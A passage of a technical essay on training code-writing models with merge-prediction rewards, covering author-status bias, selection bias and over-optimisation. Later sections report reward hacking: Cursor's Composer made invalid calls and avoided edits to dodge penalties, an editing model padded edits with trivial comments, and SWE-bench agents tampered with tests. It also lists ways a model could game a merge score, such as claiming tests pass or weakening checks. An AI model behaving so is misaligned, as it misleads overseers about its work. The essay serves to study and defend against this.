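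With so much unsettled, Dey and Mockus go too far when they recommend their model for "a highly accurate assessment of the quality of the open PRs".

### A harmless habit that predicts merging

Deleting the author's name, role and history from the training data doesn't solve the problem, because other features can reveal them. Suppose a project receives 1,000 requests from insiders and 1,000 from outsiders, and merges 90% of the insiders' requests and 60% of the outsiders'. Suppose also that 50% of insiders' requests and 10% of outsiders' contain code comments that start with a lower-case letter, a harmless habit that reviewers ignore.

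| | Insiders: merged / sent | Outsiders: merged / sent | All: merged / sent | Merge rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the habit | 450 / 500 | 60 / 100 | 510 / 600 | 85% |
| Without the habit | 450 / 500 | 540 / 900 | 990 / 1,400 | 71% |

When the two groups are combined, requests with the habit have a merge rate 14 percentage points higher because most of them come from insiders, but the habit makes no difference within either group. A predictor given only the comments would have an AUC of 0.58, even with no information about the quality of the code.

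Used as a reward, this predictor would train a code-writing model to start comments with a lower-case letter. Suppose the model writes 16 equally good patches, and eight of them start comments this way. With this predictor as the only reward, group-relative training gives those eight an advantage of +1 and the other eight −1. The model would learn to write more lower-case comments, but maintainers would have no more reason to merge its patches.

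Coding agents may provide a real example. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (Nachuma and Zibran, 2026) found that projects merged 82.6% of requests by OpenAI Codex, 53.8% of those by Devin and 43.0% of those by GitHub Copilot. The difference may partly reflect better code, but also how people use each agent. Half of the decided Codex requests had an outcome within an hour, while the median was 9 hours for Devin and 13 for Copilot. Yoshioka and colleagues found that the submitter's attributes were the most important features for Codex requests, while the size of the change and its commits mattered most for Copilot's.

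If Codex has a recognisable way of laying out code or descriptions, a predictor trained on all these agents could learn to favour that style. Using the predictor as a reward would then encourage another model to write like Codex. A critic that prefers one model's attempts has the same problem, but here the preference comes from the merge labels.

### Keeping the author's status in the model

The effect of the habit disappears if the model knows each author's status during training. A logistic regression with both features has the form

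log-odds of a merge = a + b × insider + c × habit

where "insider" and "habit" are 1 or 0. In the example, a is 0.41 and b is 1.79. Since the habit makes no difference within either group, c is 0. If the developer deletes the status and retrains, the best fit becomes

log-odds of a merge = 0.88 + 0.85 × habit

The habit now raises the score because it stands in for the author's status. It is better to include status in training and then assign every candidate patch the same status when scoring. Two patches that differ only in the habit then both score 0.60 with outsider status, or 0.90 with insider status. With a text model, the developer can add a line describing the author's status to each training example, then use the same status line for every candidate.

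Leaving the status blank when scoring isn't equivalent. If some training examples also had a blank status, the model may have learned to guess a missing status from the habit.

This method keeps the signs of quality that the model can observe within a group. If adding a regression test raises the chance of a merge for insiders and outsiders alike, the model can still learn that, even if insiders write more such tests. But the method can't remove a bias that reviewers apply to the text itself. If reviewers take lower-case comments as a sign that the author knows the project, those comments will affect merging within each group, and c will no longer be 0.

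The method also depends on accurate records of status. GitHub hides private memberships, so insiders can appear in the data as outsiders. Suppose this happens to 200 of the 1,000 insiders, who have the same habits and merge rate as the rest. The apparent outsiders then made 200 requests with the habit, of which the project merged 150 (75%), and 1,000 without it, of which the project merged 630 (63%). The habit therefore predicts merging within the group again.

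Researchers can identify some hidden insiders by their actions. Terrell and colleagues noticed that 5.9% of the merged requests from apparent outsiders had been merged by their own authors, which a real outsider can't do. They reclassified an author as an insider if, in the 90 days before the request, the author had closed an issue in the project, merged any request or closed somebody else's. They also reclassified authors who had merged the request themselves, but a predictor has to leave out this rule because it uses the outcome being predicted.

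Dividing authors only into insiders and outsiders may also be too coarse. Some outsiders have had 50 requests merged and others none, and a model may use their writing habits to tell them apart. Adding the author's number of earlier merges and recent activity at submission makes those habits less useful for predicting merges.

If the model has learned different standards for insiders and outsiders, a patch's score depends on which status the model is given for its author. Scoring every patch as if an outsider wrote it applies the standards reviewers use when they can't rely on trust, which seems preferable for a reward. But neglect may cause a larger share of closures among outsiders' requests, so those labels need the filtering for documented technical concerns described earlier.

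### Stratifying, stripping and residualising

Spangher and colleagues used three other methods to remove misleading features from their study of human judgements. When a feature appeared in more than 60% of the data, they stratified the data by that feature and fitted a separate model to each level. They deleted surface features that a simple text search could find, such as signatures and bots' notices. For the rest, they residualised the model's score by subtracting the part that the misleading features could predict.

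Stratifying by author status works in the example because the habit doesn't predict merging within either group. But it leaves less data to train on. A model trained only on the 1,000 insider requests would have only 100 rejections to learn from. Terrell and colleagues had a similar problem when they tried to match requests closely. Matching on whether a profile revealed gender cut the number of gender-neutral requests by an order of magnitude, so they had to relax the criteria.

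The strictest form of stratification is to train on preference pairs of requests by the same author in the same project, one merged and one not. If the two requests were made at about the same time, the author's standing is nearly the same for both and cancels out. But authors whose requests were all merged or all rejected provide no pairs, so the model never learns from one-time contributors. The two requests also usually address different tasks, so the model may learn which tasks are easy.

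Stripping takes little effort and suits explicit clues such as names in copyright lines, email addresses and the signatures that some coding agents add. Running an automatic formatter on both the training data and the candidates can also remove habits of spacing and layout. But stripping too much can remove signs of quality. For example, Spangher and colleagues also delete web addresses, although links to issues were part of one of their written criteria that best predicted merges.

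A tester can check what remains after stripping by training a second model to guess the author's status from the stripped text. In the example, the habit alone would give this model an AUC of 0.70. The model is more useful for finding clues that a person can then examine than for setting a target AUC of 0.5, because insiders may really write better tests or make better use of the existing code.

Residualising is easy to misapply to a reward. The formula is

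corrected score = model's score − score predicted from the misleading features

Suppose the developer treats author status as the misleading feature. In the example, the predictor trained without status gives insiders' requests an average score of 0.779 and outsiders' requests 0.721. Subtracting these averages removes the gap between the groups:

| | Original score | Corrected score, insider | Corrected score, outsider |
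|---|---|---|---|
| With the habit | 0.850 | +0.071 | +0.129 |
| Without the habit | 0.707 | −0.071 | −0.014 |

Within each group, the habit still adds 0.143 to the score. The correction subtracts the same amount from all of an author's patches, so it can't change their order. Residualising on the habit itself removes the effect, but the developer has to identify the habit first. Doing so also removes any real difference in quality that correlates with the habit. For example, if careful authors write longer descriptions, removing the effect of description length also removes some evidence of care.

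To find misleading features, Spangher and colleagues scrambled the text to see whether a model could still predict the outcome, tested whether a suspect feature still mattered with known misleading features held constant, and asked a language model whether the feature measured the item's context rather than its quality. They checked these tests by planting false clues, such as a footnote mark added to 55% of the successful jokes and 15% of the others, and the tests found all of them. A habit shared by a project's regular contributors may be harder to find because it occurs alongside everything else they do differently.

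Removing such clues can lower a predictor's measured accuracy. When Spangher and colleagues removed the effects of up to 70 misleading features from a task of predicting votes for short stories, the AUC fell from 0.79 to 0.74. A less accurate predictor can still be a better reward. In the example, removing the habit lowers the AUC from 0.58 to 0.50 but stops the predictor from rewarding a meaningless difference. Spangher and colleagues also note that controlling for a feature changes what the model measures. A merge predictor that controls for author status estimates how a project treats different patches from authors of similar status.

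### Swapping author details

A direct test for bias is to score the same patch twice with different author details. In a similar experiment on people, described by Terrell and colleagues, 243 scholars read research abstracts under varying author names and rated their scientific quality higher when the authors appeared to be men. The test is easier to run on a predictor, which can score the same patch under hundreds of names and roles without earlier versions affecting later scores.

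For a reward, changes in the order of patches matter more than the average change in score. A predictor that adds 0.5 to the log-odds of every insider's patch fails a simple swap test, but it still ranks competing patches correctly when they all have the same author details. The tester should swap the author details on all the patches for a task together, then count how often two patches switch order. Such switches would show that the predictor scores patches by different standards for different authors.

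A predictor that never receives author details passes this test automatically, even if it has learned the comment habit, so the tester also needs to swap the style. A program or language model can rewrite comments and variable names from an outsider's style into an insider's, and vice versa, while tests check that the code still behaves the same. If the insider's version scores higher in both directions, the predictor has learned to prefer that style.

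That preference may still be legitimate, because an insider's variable names may follow a convention that helps everyone read the code. To check, the tester can show some of the rewritten pairs to maintainers without naming the authors. If the maintainers find no difference in quality between versions that the predictor scores very differently, the tester should remove the feature.

### The lack of fairness audits

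No one appears to have published an audit of a merge predictor for bias by gender or ethnicity. The closest work is by Islam and colleagues, who tested their triage tool, PredCR, for bias against new authors. They worried that a predictor based on past records would unfairly mark newcomers' changes as likely to be abandoned. PredCR's AUC averaged 0.787 for new authors, compared with about 0.85 for all authors. The new-author figure was 21% to 30% higher, in relative terms, than the earlier method's.

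This shows that PredCR ranks newcomers' changes fairly well against one another, but it doesn't show whether PredCR scores them too low compared with other people's changes. If a predictor subtracted 2 from the log-odds of every newcomer's change, its AUC among newcomers would stay the same, but reviewers using a queue sorted by score would see those changes later.

Checking calibration separately for each group wouldn't show whether the predictor is biased either. A predictor that gives insiders' changes a 0.9 chance of merging and outsiders' changes 0.6 is perfectly calibrated if those are the project's merge rates, even if the project treats outsiders unfairly. Any test that uses the same merge decisions as its standard will count the reviewers' bias as correct.

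An audit therefore needs verdicts from reviewers who don't know who wrote each patch, as in METR's study. Suppose such blind reviewers would accept 80% of the insiders' patches and 70% of the outsiders'. Then 10 percentage points of the 30-point gap between the groups' merge rates would reflect the patches themselves, and the other 20 would come from the contributors' standing or other circumstances of the original decision. The auditor can then compare the predictor's average scores for each group on the patches that blind reviewers accepted. Lower scores for outsiders would suggest that the predictor had learned to penalise them.

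Such an audit can go out of date as projects change how they treat unfamiliar contributors. Rahman and colleagues cite a study of how AI-generated contributions affected 294 repositories, which estimated that the merge rate of one-time contributors was 18.18% lower than it would have been without them. If projects have become more suspicious of unfamiliar contributors, a predictor retrained on recent decisions could favour insiders' habits more strongly than earlier versions.

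## Correcting for the changes that were never submitted or decided

Suppose that maintainers judged every pull request perfectly and ignored who wrote it. Merge records would still give a distorted picture, because they cover only changes that somebody submitted and a project decided on. A predictor trained on them estimates

P(merged | change, submitted, decided)

A reward has to score anything a code-writing model might produce, including patches that no developer would have submitted. Changes that were never submitted or decided have no label, which creates selection bias. This is a separate problem from biased decisions, which give some changes the wrong label.

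A project's bias against outsiders can push a predictor in opposite directions, depending on whether it is trained on merge decisions or on how merged changes turned out. Rambachan and Roth (2020), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, analysed labels that exist only when a biased decision-maker takes a particular action. In their baseline model, a rule trained on such labels favours the group that faced the bias, and stronger bias increases the advantage. Suppose a project merges outsiders' changes only when they are excellent, and a developer trains a predictor on which merged changes later caused bugs. Outsiders' merged changes cause fewer bugs, so this predictor favours outsiders. A predictor trained on the merge decisions would disfavour them.

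### Four filters between writing and labelling

Developers filter changes before reviewers do, by choosing which ones to submit. In *Mind the Gap*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied 3,820 active forks of popular GitHub projects, each with at least ten stars and 100 commits of its own. The median fork had submitted only 7.19% of its own commits in pull requests to the original project, and the projects merged about 90% of the requests they received.

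The other commits weren't necessarily bad, since Zhu and colleagues accept that many were deliberately local, such as customisations and experiments. They screened about 500,000 of them and found 12,284 cases in which a repository could have used a commit it didn't have. Forks like these are nearly separate projects, so ordinary contributors probably submit a much larger share of their work.

People who use coding agents filter heavily too. In the sessions Baumann and colleagues studied, users deleted 29.8% of the code that agents wrote before committing anything. They also objected to the agent's output in 45.7% of turns, often by correcting it or reporting a failure. A reward model has to score the drafts that prompted those objections, but merge records contain mostly the code that remained after this filtering.

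The second filter is who contributes to a project at all. Rahman and colleagues cite research in which casual contributors made up 48.98% of the contributors to popular projects but wrote only 1.73% of the commits. In another study they cite, about 30% of surveyed people whose requests had been rejected said the rejection demotivated them or discouraged further contributions. Project rules on AI also affect which changes are submitted. By early counts, 118 of the 1,000 most-starred repositories had a policy on AI, and 78% of those policies allowed AI-assisted contributions. Projects that ban such contributions provide few usable decisions about them.

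Some submitted changes never get a review. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) examined pull requests that maintainers had marked as low-quality AI output, and found that maintainers closed most of them without any comment or review. When maintainers did give a reason, it sometimes had nothing to do with the code. Maintainers of the web framework Flask and the data library pandas closed requests for looking AI-written.

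Decisions made without comment may depend more on the project than on the patch. *Merged, Not Measured* compared performance fixes by GitHub's Copilot that projects had merged or rejected without comment. The 41 merged fixes and 70 rejected ones had similar descriptions and diff sizes, but the merged fixes came from repositories that had merged 77% of earlier pull requests from agents, against 45% for the rejected ones.

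Merged agent code has also quickly become more likely to get a human review. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that over half of merged agent requests had no human review in mid-2025. By early 2026, that share had fallen towards the level for human-written requests, about 14%. These figures count only recorded reviews, and *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) cautions that maintainers may inspect a request without recording a review.

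Dataset builders add the last filter when they choose which projects and years to include. For example, *An Empirical Study of Visual Artifacts in Pull Request Descriptions* (2026) kept only repositories created since August 2021 that had at least 10 contributors, 500 commits, 50 closed pull requests and a year of history. That still left 6.5 million requests, but none from small or long-established projects. Themis's thresholds and the star counts that other studies use have a similar effect. The years matter because of trends like the one Agarwal and colleagues found, which makes a merge from mid-2025 weaker evidence that a person read an agent's code than a merge from 2026.

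### The same predictor on human and model code

Suppose a flaw occurs in 1% of human submissions and 20% of a model's samples. Suppose also that a predictor rejects half of the flawed patches and accepts all the sound ones.

| Per 1,000 patches | Flawed | Flawed and passed | Sound and passed | Flawed share of what passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human submissions | 10 | 5 | 990 | 0.5% |
| Model samples | 200 | 100 | 800 | 11% |

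The predictor's AUC is 0.75 in both rows, so the AUC doesn't reflect the difference in the share of passing patches that are flawed. The predictor would have to catch about 98% of the flaws, instead of half, to reduce the flawed share of the model's passing patches to 0.5%.

The model may not write worse code than people do. If people also write the flaw into 200 of every 1,000 patches but discard 192 of those 200 before submitting, 8 of the remaining 808 patches have it, or about 1%. Their own checking would then explain the whole difference.

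The assumption that the predictor catches half of the flaws in both cases is probably generous. At a rate of 1%, a training set of 10,000 human requests contains only about 100 examples of the flaw, and a model's flaws can look different from people's. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), a review, describes a study that ran nine patch-checking methods on 1,988 patches from the repair tool PraPR. All the patches had passed the tests, but only 83 were correct. Learned classifiers and similarity-based methods did worse on these patches than on the ones in their original evaluations. The review concludes that a checker calibrated on small template-based edits needs new validation before use on larger patches by coding agents.

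A feature's association with merging can also differ between human and agent requests. Yoshioka and colleagues found that more review activity went with a higher chance of merging for human requests but a lower one for agent requests. A reward can't use review activity, but if the associations for features of the code reverse in the same way, a predictor trained on human requests would train a code-writing model to make changes that are less likely to be merged. Separate results for human and agent requests, like those of Pansuriya and colleagues, don't show how a predictor trained on one group performs on the other. A predictor can also fail when moved from artificial tasks to deployed work, as the benchmark-trained critic did on real outcomes.

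### The selective labels problem

Statisticians have met this difficulty in other fields. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) describes judges who decide whether to release defendants on bail. We learn whether a defendant would fail to return to court only if the judge releases them, so the judges' decisions determine which cases have labels.

Authors first limit which code changes can be labelled by not submitting some of them. If the label is something that happens after a merge, such as a bug or a revert, maintainers limit the set further by choosing which changes to merge.

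D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, uses loans to explain what can still be learned when some outcomes are missing. If a system would refuse a loan that an officer approved, the repayment record shows who was right, but a loan that the officer refused has no repayment record. Without further assumptions, the data therefore give only a range for the share of the system's approvals that are wrong. Suppose a predictor passes 900 patches, and people submitted and reviewed 300 of them and found 30 flawed. The flawed share of the 900 could be anywhere from about 3%, if the other 600 are all sound, to 70%, if they are all flawed.

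Lakkaraju and colleagues use differences between judges to compare an algorithm with human decisions. Their method, called contraction, starts with the defendants whom the most lenient judge released. The algorithm detains the riskiest of these until its release rate matches that of a stricter judge. The algorithm and the stricter judge can then be compared on how many of the defendants they release fail to appear. This works if judges receive similar cases, which *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) also assumes. Maintainers often choose what they review, so their cases aren't similar. Contraction also can't correct for patches that were never submitted, because no maintainer has decided on them.

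### Inverse-probability weighting

The standard correction gives more weight to the kinds of change that rarely get a label. If a change with features x has probability P(labelled | x) of being labelled, its weight is

w = 1 / P(labelled | x)

Suppose authors write 100 small fixes and 100 large refactorings. They submit 90 of the fixes and 10 of the refactorings, and the project merges 81 of the fixes and 5 of the refactorings. The raw merge rate is 86%. Weighting each merged change by the inverse of the submission rate for its type gives (81 / 0.9 + 5 / 0.1) / 200, or 70%, as an estimate of the merge rate if authors had submitted everything.

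The 70% estimate is right only if the 10 submitted refactorings resemble the 90 withheld ones. Authors probably submitted their best, which would make the estimate too high. Weighting can't correct for authors' reasons for withholding changes if those reasons aren't in the data.

Reweighting also requires every kind of change to have some chance of being labelled, a condition called positivity. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) argues that this condition rarely holds under selective labels, because the cases that experts find easiest to rule out never appear among the labelled ones. For example, a patch might call a library that doesn't exist, a fault that *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (2025) mentions as characteristic of AI-generated code. A person who runs the code finds the fault at once and fixes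 it before submitting. If the records contain no such patch, there are no examples to give more weight to, and the predictor has to extrapolate.

Another practical obstacle is that merge records contain no trace of unsubmitted code, whereas courts keep records of the defendants they detain. Nobody can therefore estimate the chance of submission from merge records. A developer can instead train a classifier to distinguish the model's patches from submitted human ones, using equal numbers of each. If the classifier gives a human patch a probability p of coming from the model, that patch gets the weight p / (1 − p), which is 1 at p = 0.5 and 99 at p = 0.99. If the model has a recognisable style, nearly all human patches get weights close to zero, and the few that resemble the model's patches dominate the training.

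De-Arteaga and colleagues propose to fill the gap by using experts' decisions as labels where experts almost always decide the same way. They tried this on the first referral for each of 47,305 children in a child maltreatment hotline's records, where outcomes exist only for the calls that staff chose to investigate. In a version with partly simulated labels, a model trained only on investigated calls did badly on calls that staff had confidently and correctly dismissed, and testing it on investigated calls alone didn't reveal the problem. With the real labels, adding the experts' decisions made little difference to overall performance, probably because staff had dismissed few calls with such confidence.

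For code, this would mean labelling patches that don't compile as bad, since authors almost never submit them. That seems safe. But it would be a mistake to label AI-written pull requests as bad just because some maintainers close them all on sight, since those maintainers do so as a policy and not because of what they know about the code.

### Getting labels for the missing changes

The most direct remedy is to have people judge patches the model wrote, whether or not anyone would have submitted them. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) did this with 296 AI patches. The patches people judge should be a random sample of what the model produces for the tasks it will train on, including the failures.

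Reviewers will disagree about some of these changes. The review of patch correctness describes a study in which 35 professional developers assessed 189 patches, with five judgements per patch, and all five agreed on only 118. These developers weren't the projects' own maintainers, who might agree more often, but several reviewers should still judge at least part of the sample.

Language models can stretch a small number of human labels if the human sample is random. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) had two models label pull requests, and one of its researchers then labelled 480 of them without seeing the models' answers. The sample had known sampling rates, so the researchers could correct the models' totals:

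corrected share = share according to the model + average of (human label − model label) in the sample

If a model labels 10% of patches as flawed, and people checking a random sample find a flaw rate 6 percentage points higher than the model did on that sample, the corrected estimate is 16%. Agreement between models can't replace this human check, because both models in the study labelled most maintainer rejections as unclear, even when they agreed with each other.

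Another remedy, once the predictor is in use, is to review a random share of the patches that it scores low. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) points out that rejecting a case yields no outcome to learn from. Suppose a predictor rejects 800 patches and maintainers review a random 5% of them, or 40. Each reviewed patch then counts for 20, so if maintainers would accept 10 of the 40, the predictor is turning away about 200 good patches, though with so small a sample the true number could be anywhere from about 110 to 320. This is again inverse-probability weighting, but here the developer sets the probabilities, so they are known and never zero.

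The predictor can also abstain on unfamiliar patches and leave them to tests or people. Its own confidence is a poor basis for deciding when to abstain. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that ordinary deferral methods rely on a model's assessment of its own performance, which nobody can check where there are no labels. They suggest deferring according to how likely a case was to be labelled. The classifier that distinguishes model patches from human ones could be used for this, but if it relies on the model's style, the predictor will abstain on nearly every patch. If the predictor abstains on only some of a task's patches, it is safer to ignore its scores for all of them, because any score filled in for the missing ones would affect the ranking.

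### When the score decides what maintainers see

Merge predictors can also damage the records that later predictors learn from. Suppose a project would accept 60% of a certain kind of change, but its records happen to show only 40 merges out of 100 such requests. A predictor trained on these records gives this kind of change a score of 0.4. If maintainers see only requests that score above 0.5, they never see this kind of change again, so no new evidence can correct the mistake. If the system automatically closes the hidden requests, the error grows. After 300 such closures, the records show 40 merges out of 400 requests, and the next predictor gives a score of 0.1.

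When a predictor scores a kind of change too high, the error tends to correct itself, because those changes reach the maintainers, who reject some of them, and the rejections enter the data. Scores that are too low can persist because the changes may never be submitted. This feedback loop therefore makes predictors too pessimistic about unusual changes, unless maintainers start to trust the scores and merge whatever scores high.

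Dao and colleagues recommend a gate of this kind for agent requests. Projects would flag requests that add more than 500 lines, quickly reject complex ones that come without a plan, and enforce a 14-day limit. The researchers also warn that rejecting agents' requests faster could start a feedback loop that slows adoption even as agents improve, and they suggest exceptions for requests linked to an issue.

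Past decisions correlate with later ones even without a predictor. In *Merged, Not Measured*, projects accepted 37% of an agent's performance fixes if they had never seen that agent before, and 70% if they had already merged 20 or more of its requests. Maintainers may have come to trust the agent with experience, or projects that like agents may have merged more of their work. Either way, an agent can't build up a record with a project if a gate blocks its requests.

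Pansuriya and colleagues advise using their predictor only to inform maintainers. This weakens the feedback loop but doesn't remove it, because maintainers may never read a request at the bottom of a long queue. A project that sorts or filters requests by score should record each one's score and whether a person saw it. It should label hidden requests as undecided, not rejected, and send a random few to the maintainers regardless of their scores.

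## Using the score in training without its being gamed

Better labels and corrections for bias make a predictor more accurate on existing patches, but using its score to train a code-writing model changes the patches being scored. The model produces more of whatever raises the predicted merge probability, whether or not the code gets better. If training goes too far, quality can stop improving or get worse while the score keeps rising, which researchers call over-optimisation.

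### Picking the best of eight

Suppose that the predictor's score for a patch has two parts:

score = quality + presentation

Presentation means anything that raises the score without improving the code, such as a longer description. Suppose also that the two parts are independent and normally distributed across a model's patches for one task, with standard deviations of 0.5 and 1. The score's standard deviation is then √(0.25 + 1), or 1.12. The highest of eight draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.42 standard deviations above the mean, so picking the highest-scoring of eight patches raises the score by an average of 1.59.

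This gain is split between quality and presentation in proportion to their variances, 0.25 and 1, so quality rises by 0.32 and presentation by 1.27. A perfect judge, selecting on quality alone, would have raised quality by 0.71, more than twice as much.

With these assumptions, quality lags behind the score but never falls, however many patches there are to choose from. It can fall if presentation can also reduce quality. Suppose every patch loses 0.1 × presentation² in quality, because comments and descriptions can be too long as well as too short. The table shows the average change compared with picking a patch at random.

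| Patches to choose from | Presentation | Quality, without the cost | Quality, with the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | +0.92 | +0.23 | +0.19 |
| 8 | +1.27 | +0.32 | +0.21 |
| 64 | +2.10 | +0.52 | +0.15 |
| 1,000 | +2.90 | +0.72 | −0.05 |

With the cost included, quality peaks when the score selects from about ten patches, and the highest-scoring patch of 1,000 is slightly worse than a random pick. A developer who tested the score only on groups of four and eight would conclude that selecting from larger groups improves quality.

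Quality can also fall if the predictor learned a pattern that doesn't hold outside its training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model may keep giving longer answers higher scores even after extra length has stopped helping.

### The over-optimisation curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect for answers to general instructions in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements were too expensive to collect in the numbers they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained and validated smaller reward models on those labels. Finally, they optimised answers against a small model and checked the results with the large one.

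They measured the amount of optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which describes how far the new distribution of outputs has moved from the starting model's:

KL = average of log(P_new(output) / P_start(output)) over the new outputs

For best-of-n selection, this has a simple formula:

KL = log n − (n − 1) / n

Picking the best of 8 gives a KL of 1.20, and the best of 1,000 gives 5.91. With d = √KL, the large model's scores followed these curves:

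best-of-n: R = d (α − β d)

reinforcement learning: R = d (α − β log d)

Here R is the gain in the large model's score, α mainly sets how fast it rises at first, and β sets how strongly it bends downwards. The gain peaks at d = α / (2β) for best-of-n and at d = exp(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

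Larger reward models withstood more optimisation. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so a KL value that is safe for one method doesn't carry over to the other.

Training directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model, doesn't prevent over-optimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve describing over-optimisation in reinforcement learning also fitted these methods. Correcting for answer length did not prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

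More data delays the peak, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, trained reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter model. The best achievable gain grew roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL budget. By this rule, ten times as many comparisons justify only about 2.3 more units of KL. The pattern also held when random noise flipped a third of the labels. But errors in merge labels often depend on the author or the project, and collecting more records of the same kind doesn't average those out.

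### Learned rewards for code in practice

No published reinforcement learning run appears to use a merge predictor as the reward. The published uses of scores trained on merge outcomes are those of the OpenHands critic: selecting among attempts, stopping early and filtering training data.

GitHub Copilot has used a similar kind of score to filter code suggestions, according to Cursor, a company that makes a code editor. The filter calculated the score from 11 features and hid suggestions that scored below 15%. Cursor's best guess is that the score predicted whether the user would accept the suggestion. Cursor trained its own suggestion model with reinforcement learning instead, so that the model would produce fewer bad suggestions in the first place.

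Cursor also trains its coding agent, Composer, on how users respond to it. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) reports a live experiment in which the agent's edits remained in the code 2.28% more often and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. These rewards come from users' behaviour rather than a merge predictor, but Composer still learned to exploit them.

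Cursor originally discarded training examples in which its Composer model had made an invalid tool call, such as a malformed command. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because this let it avoid a penalty. Cursor fixed this by counting the invalid calls as negative examples. A merge-based reward that discards patches that were neither merged nor rejected could have the same flaw, since a model could avoid penalties by writing patches that nobody wants to review.

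Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that Composer was making fewer edits and changed the reward.

Microsoft's *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes a failure closer to the presentation example. The researchers wanted the model to suggest several related edits at once, so they took a reward based on a language model's judgement and added a bonus for the number of edits. The model learned to add meaningless edits such as trivial comments. Nine versions trained with the bonus had a median acceptance rate of 30.7% on an offline benchmark, compared with 34.4% for nine trained without it. The two groups also differed in other ways, so the bonus may not explain the whole gap.

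Other recent work on code rewards has avoided training a separate judge. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) rewarded similarity to a reference solution in code repair and left training a reward model to future work. Testing a similarity reward on a single benchmark can be misleading. In *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (2026), Ouyang, Qian and colleagues found that one such reward raised a model's success rate on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, from 65.2% to 68.9%. The same reward lowered the success rate on LiveCodeBench, a newer and more varied set, from 13.4% to 7.1%.

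### What a coding model could exploit

The most obvious way for a code-writing model to raise its score would be to rewrite the pull request's description and leave the patch alone. Removing the description from E-PRedictor's input lowered the AUC far more than removing the code did. *Merged, Not Measured* cites a 2024 study of 18,256 pull requests with descriptions generated by Copilot, which found that projects merged these pull requests more often and reviewed them faster.

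A model can also easily add links to issues. In Spangher and colleagues' study, having a clear message with links to issues was among the written criteria that best predicted merges. But *Maintenance and Support in Community-Driven Scientific Pipeline Ecosystems* reports that, before adjusting for other features, projects were more likely to close a request without merging it if it contained a web address. A model could learn to add or remove links depending on the projects in the predictor's training data.

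Signs of testing also predict merging. In the nf-core projects, pull requests that mentioned tests were more likely to be merged. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) found that, among 33,596 pull requests from coding agents, the unmerged ones more often had several failed automated checks. A model could game the score by writing that all tests pass, or by adding tests that would pass on any code. If the reward uses check results, the model could also weaken the checks.

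The same study found that unmerged requests changed more lines and files. A code-generating model could therefore raise its score by leaving out a difficult case or the tests for it. Penalising size can be reasonable. *BoostAPR* (2026), a method for training models to repair code, deliberately subtracts a penalty for large edits but combines it with test results. A merge predictor used alone doesn't test whether the smaller patch still works.

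A merge predictor could reward a model for adding or removing a single line of text that does nothing to improve the code. *Reliable Mining of Heterogeneous AI Coding-Agent Data* (2026) examined a co-author line that some coding agents add to their commits. Projects merged 55.6% of pull requests with the line and 77.5% of those without it. Among GitHub Copilot's requests, however, those with the line had a merge rate 41.9 percentage points higher than those without it. The overall pattern comes largely from OpenAI's Codex, which rarely adds the line and has a high merge rate. A predictor trained on all the agents could therefore teach a model to drop the line, while one trained only on Copilot's requests could teach it to add the line.

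### Scoring the code without its description

The simplest safeguard is to remove the description from the predictor's input. The developer should retrain the predictor without descriptions rather than leave the field blank, because a blank description may itself be correlated with a merge or a rejection. Removing the description would have done little harm in the MathlibPR benchmark, where Codex ranked changes slightly better from the code alone than with the extra information.

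The code still contains comments and names that can influence the score. One CodeFavor model became less accurate when comments remained in the code, and Microsoft's editing model exploited its bonus partly through comments. Stripping all comments would remove useful explanations along with the padding. A developer can instead score each patch with and without its comments and have people inspect the patches whose scores change most. The length correction failed in direct preference training, which is a reason not to rely on removing one feature at a time.

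### Requiring tests to pass first

A patch that fails reliable tests should not be able to compensate with a high merge score. The simplest rule is

reward = merge score, if the patch passes the tests

reward = 0, otherwise

Shum and colleagues' combined reward has a similar effect, because it ranks passing patches above failing ones. Microsoft's researchers also use fixed checks mainly to reject invalid edits, and let a language model decide whether to approve an edit. The checks can be too strict, though. Versions of their model that were also penalised for valid but clumsily expressed edits tended to do worse at completing code.

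Tests are a weaker safeguard when they accept wrong solutions. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) had language models look for patches that passed the tests but behaved differently from the reference solution. Claude Sonnet 4 found one for 22.4% of 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, and the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 for 57.8%. Extra tests written by language models also need checking, since 61.9% of those meant to catch such patches failed on the reference solution.

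Watching how an agent reaches its answer can catch some of the cheating that tests miss. The Qwen Team (2026) found in *The Verification Horizon* that agents were looking up published fixes and tampering with tests. The team added a filter for poor tasks and a monitor for suspicious actions. Across three versions of SWE-bench, the share of tasks solved by cheating fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, while the share solved legitimately rose from 40.22% to 60.53%.

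Cao and He (2026), in *ExecuCritic*, use tests to decide how much to trust a learned critic. For each group of attempts at a task, they calculate

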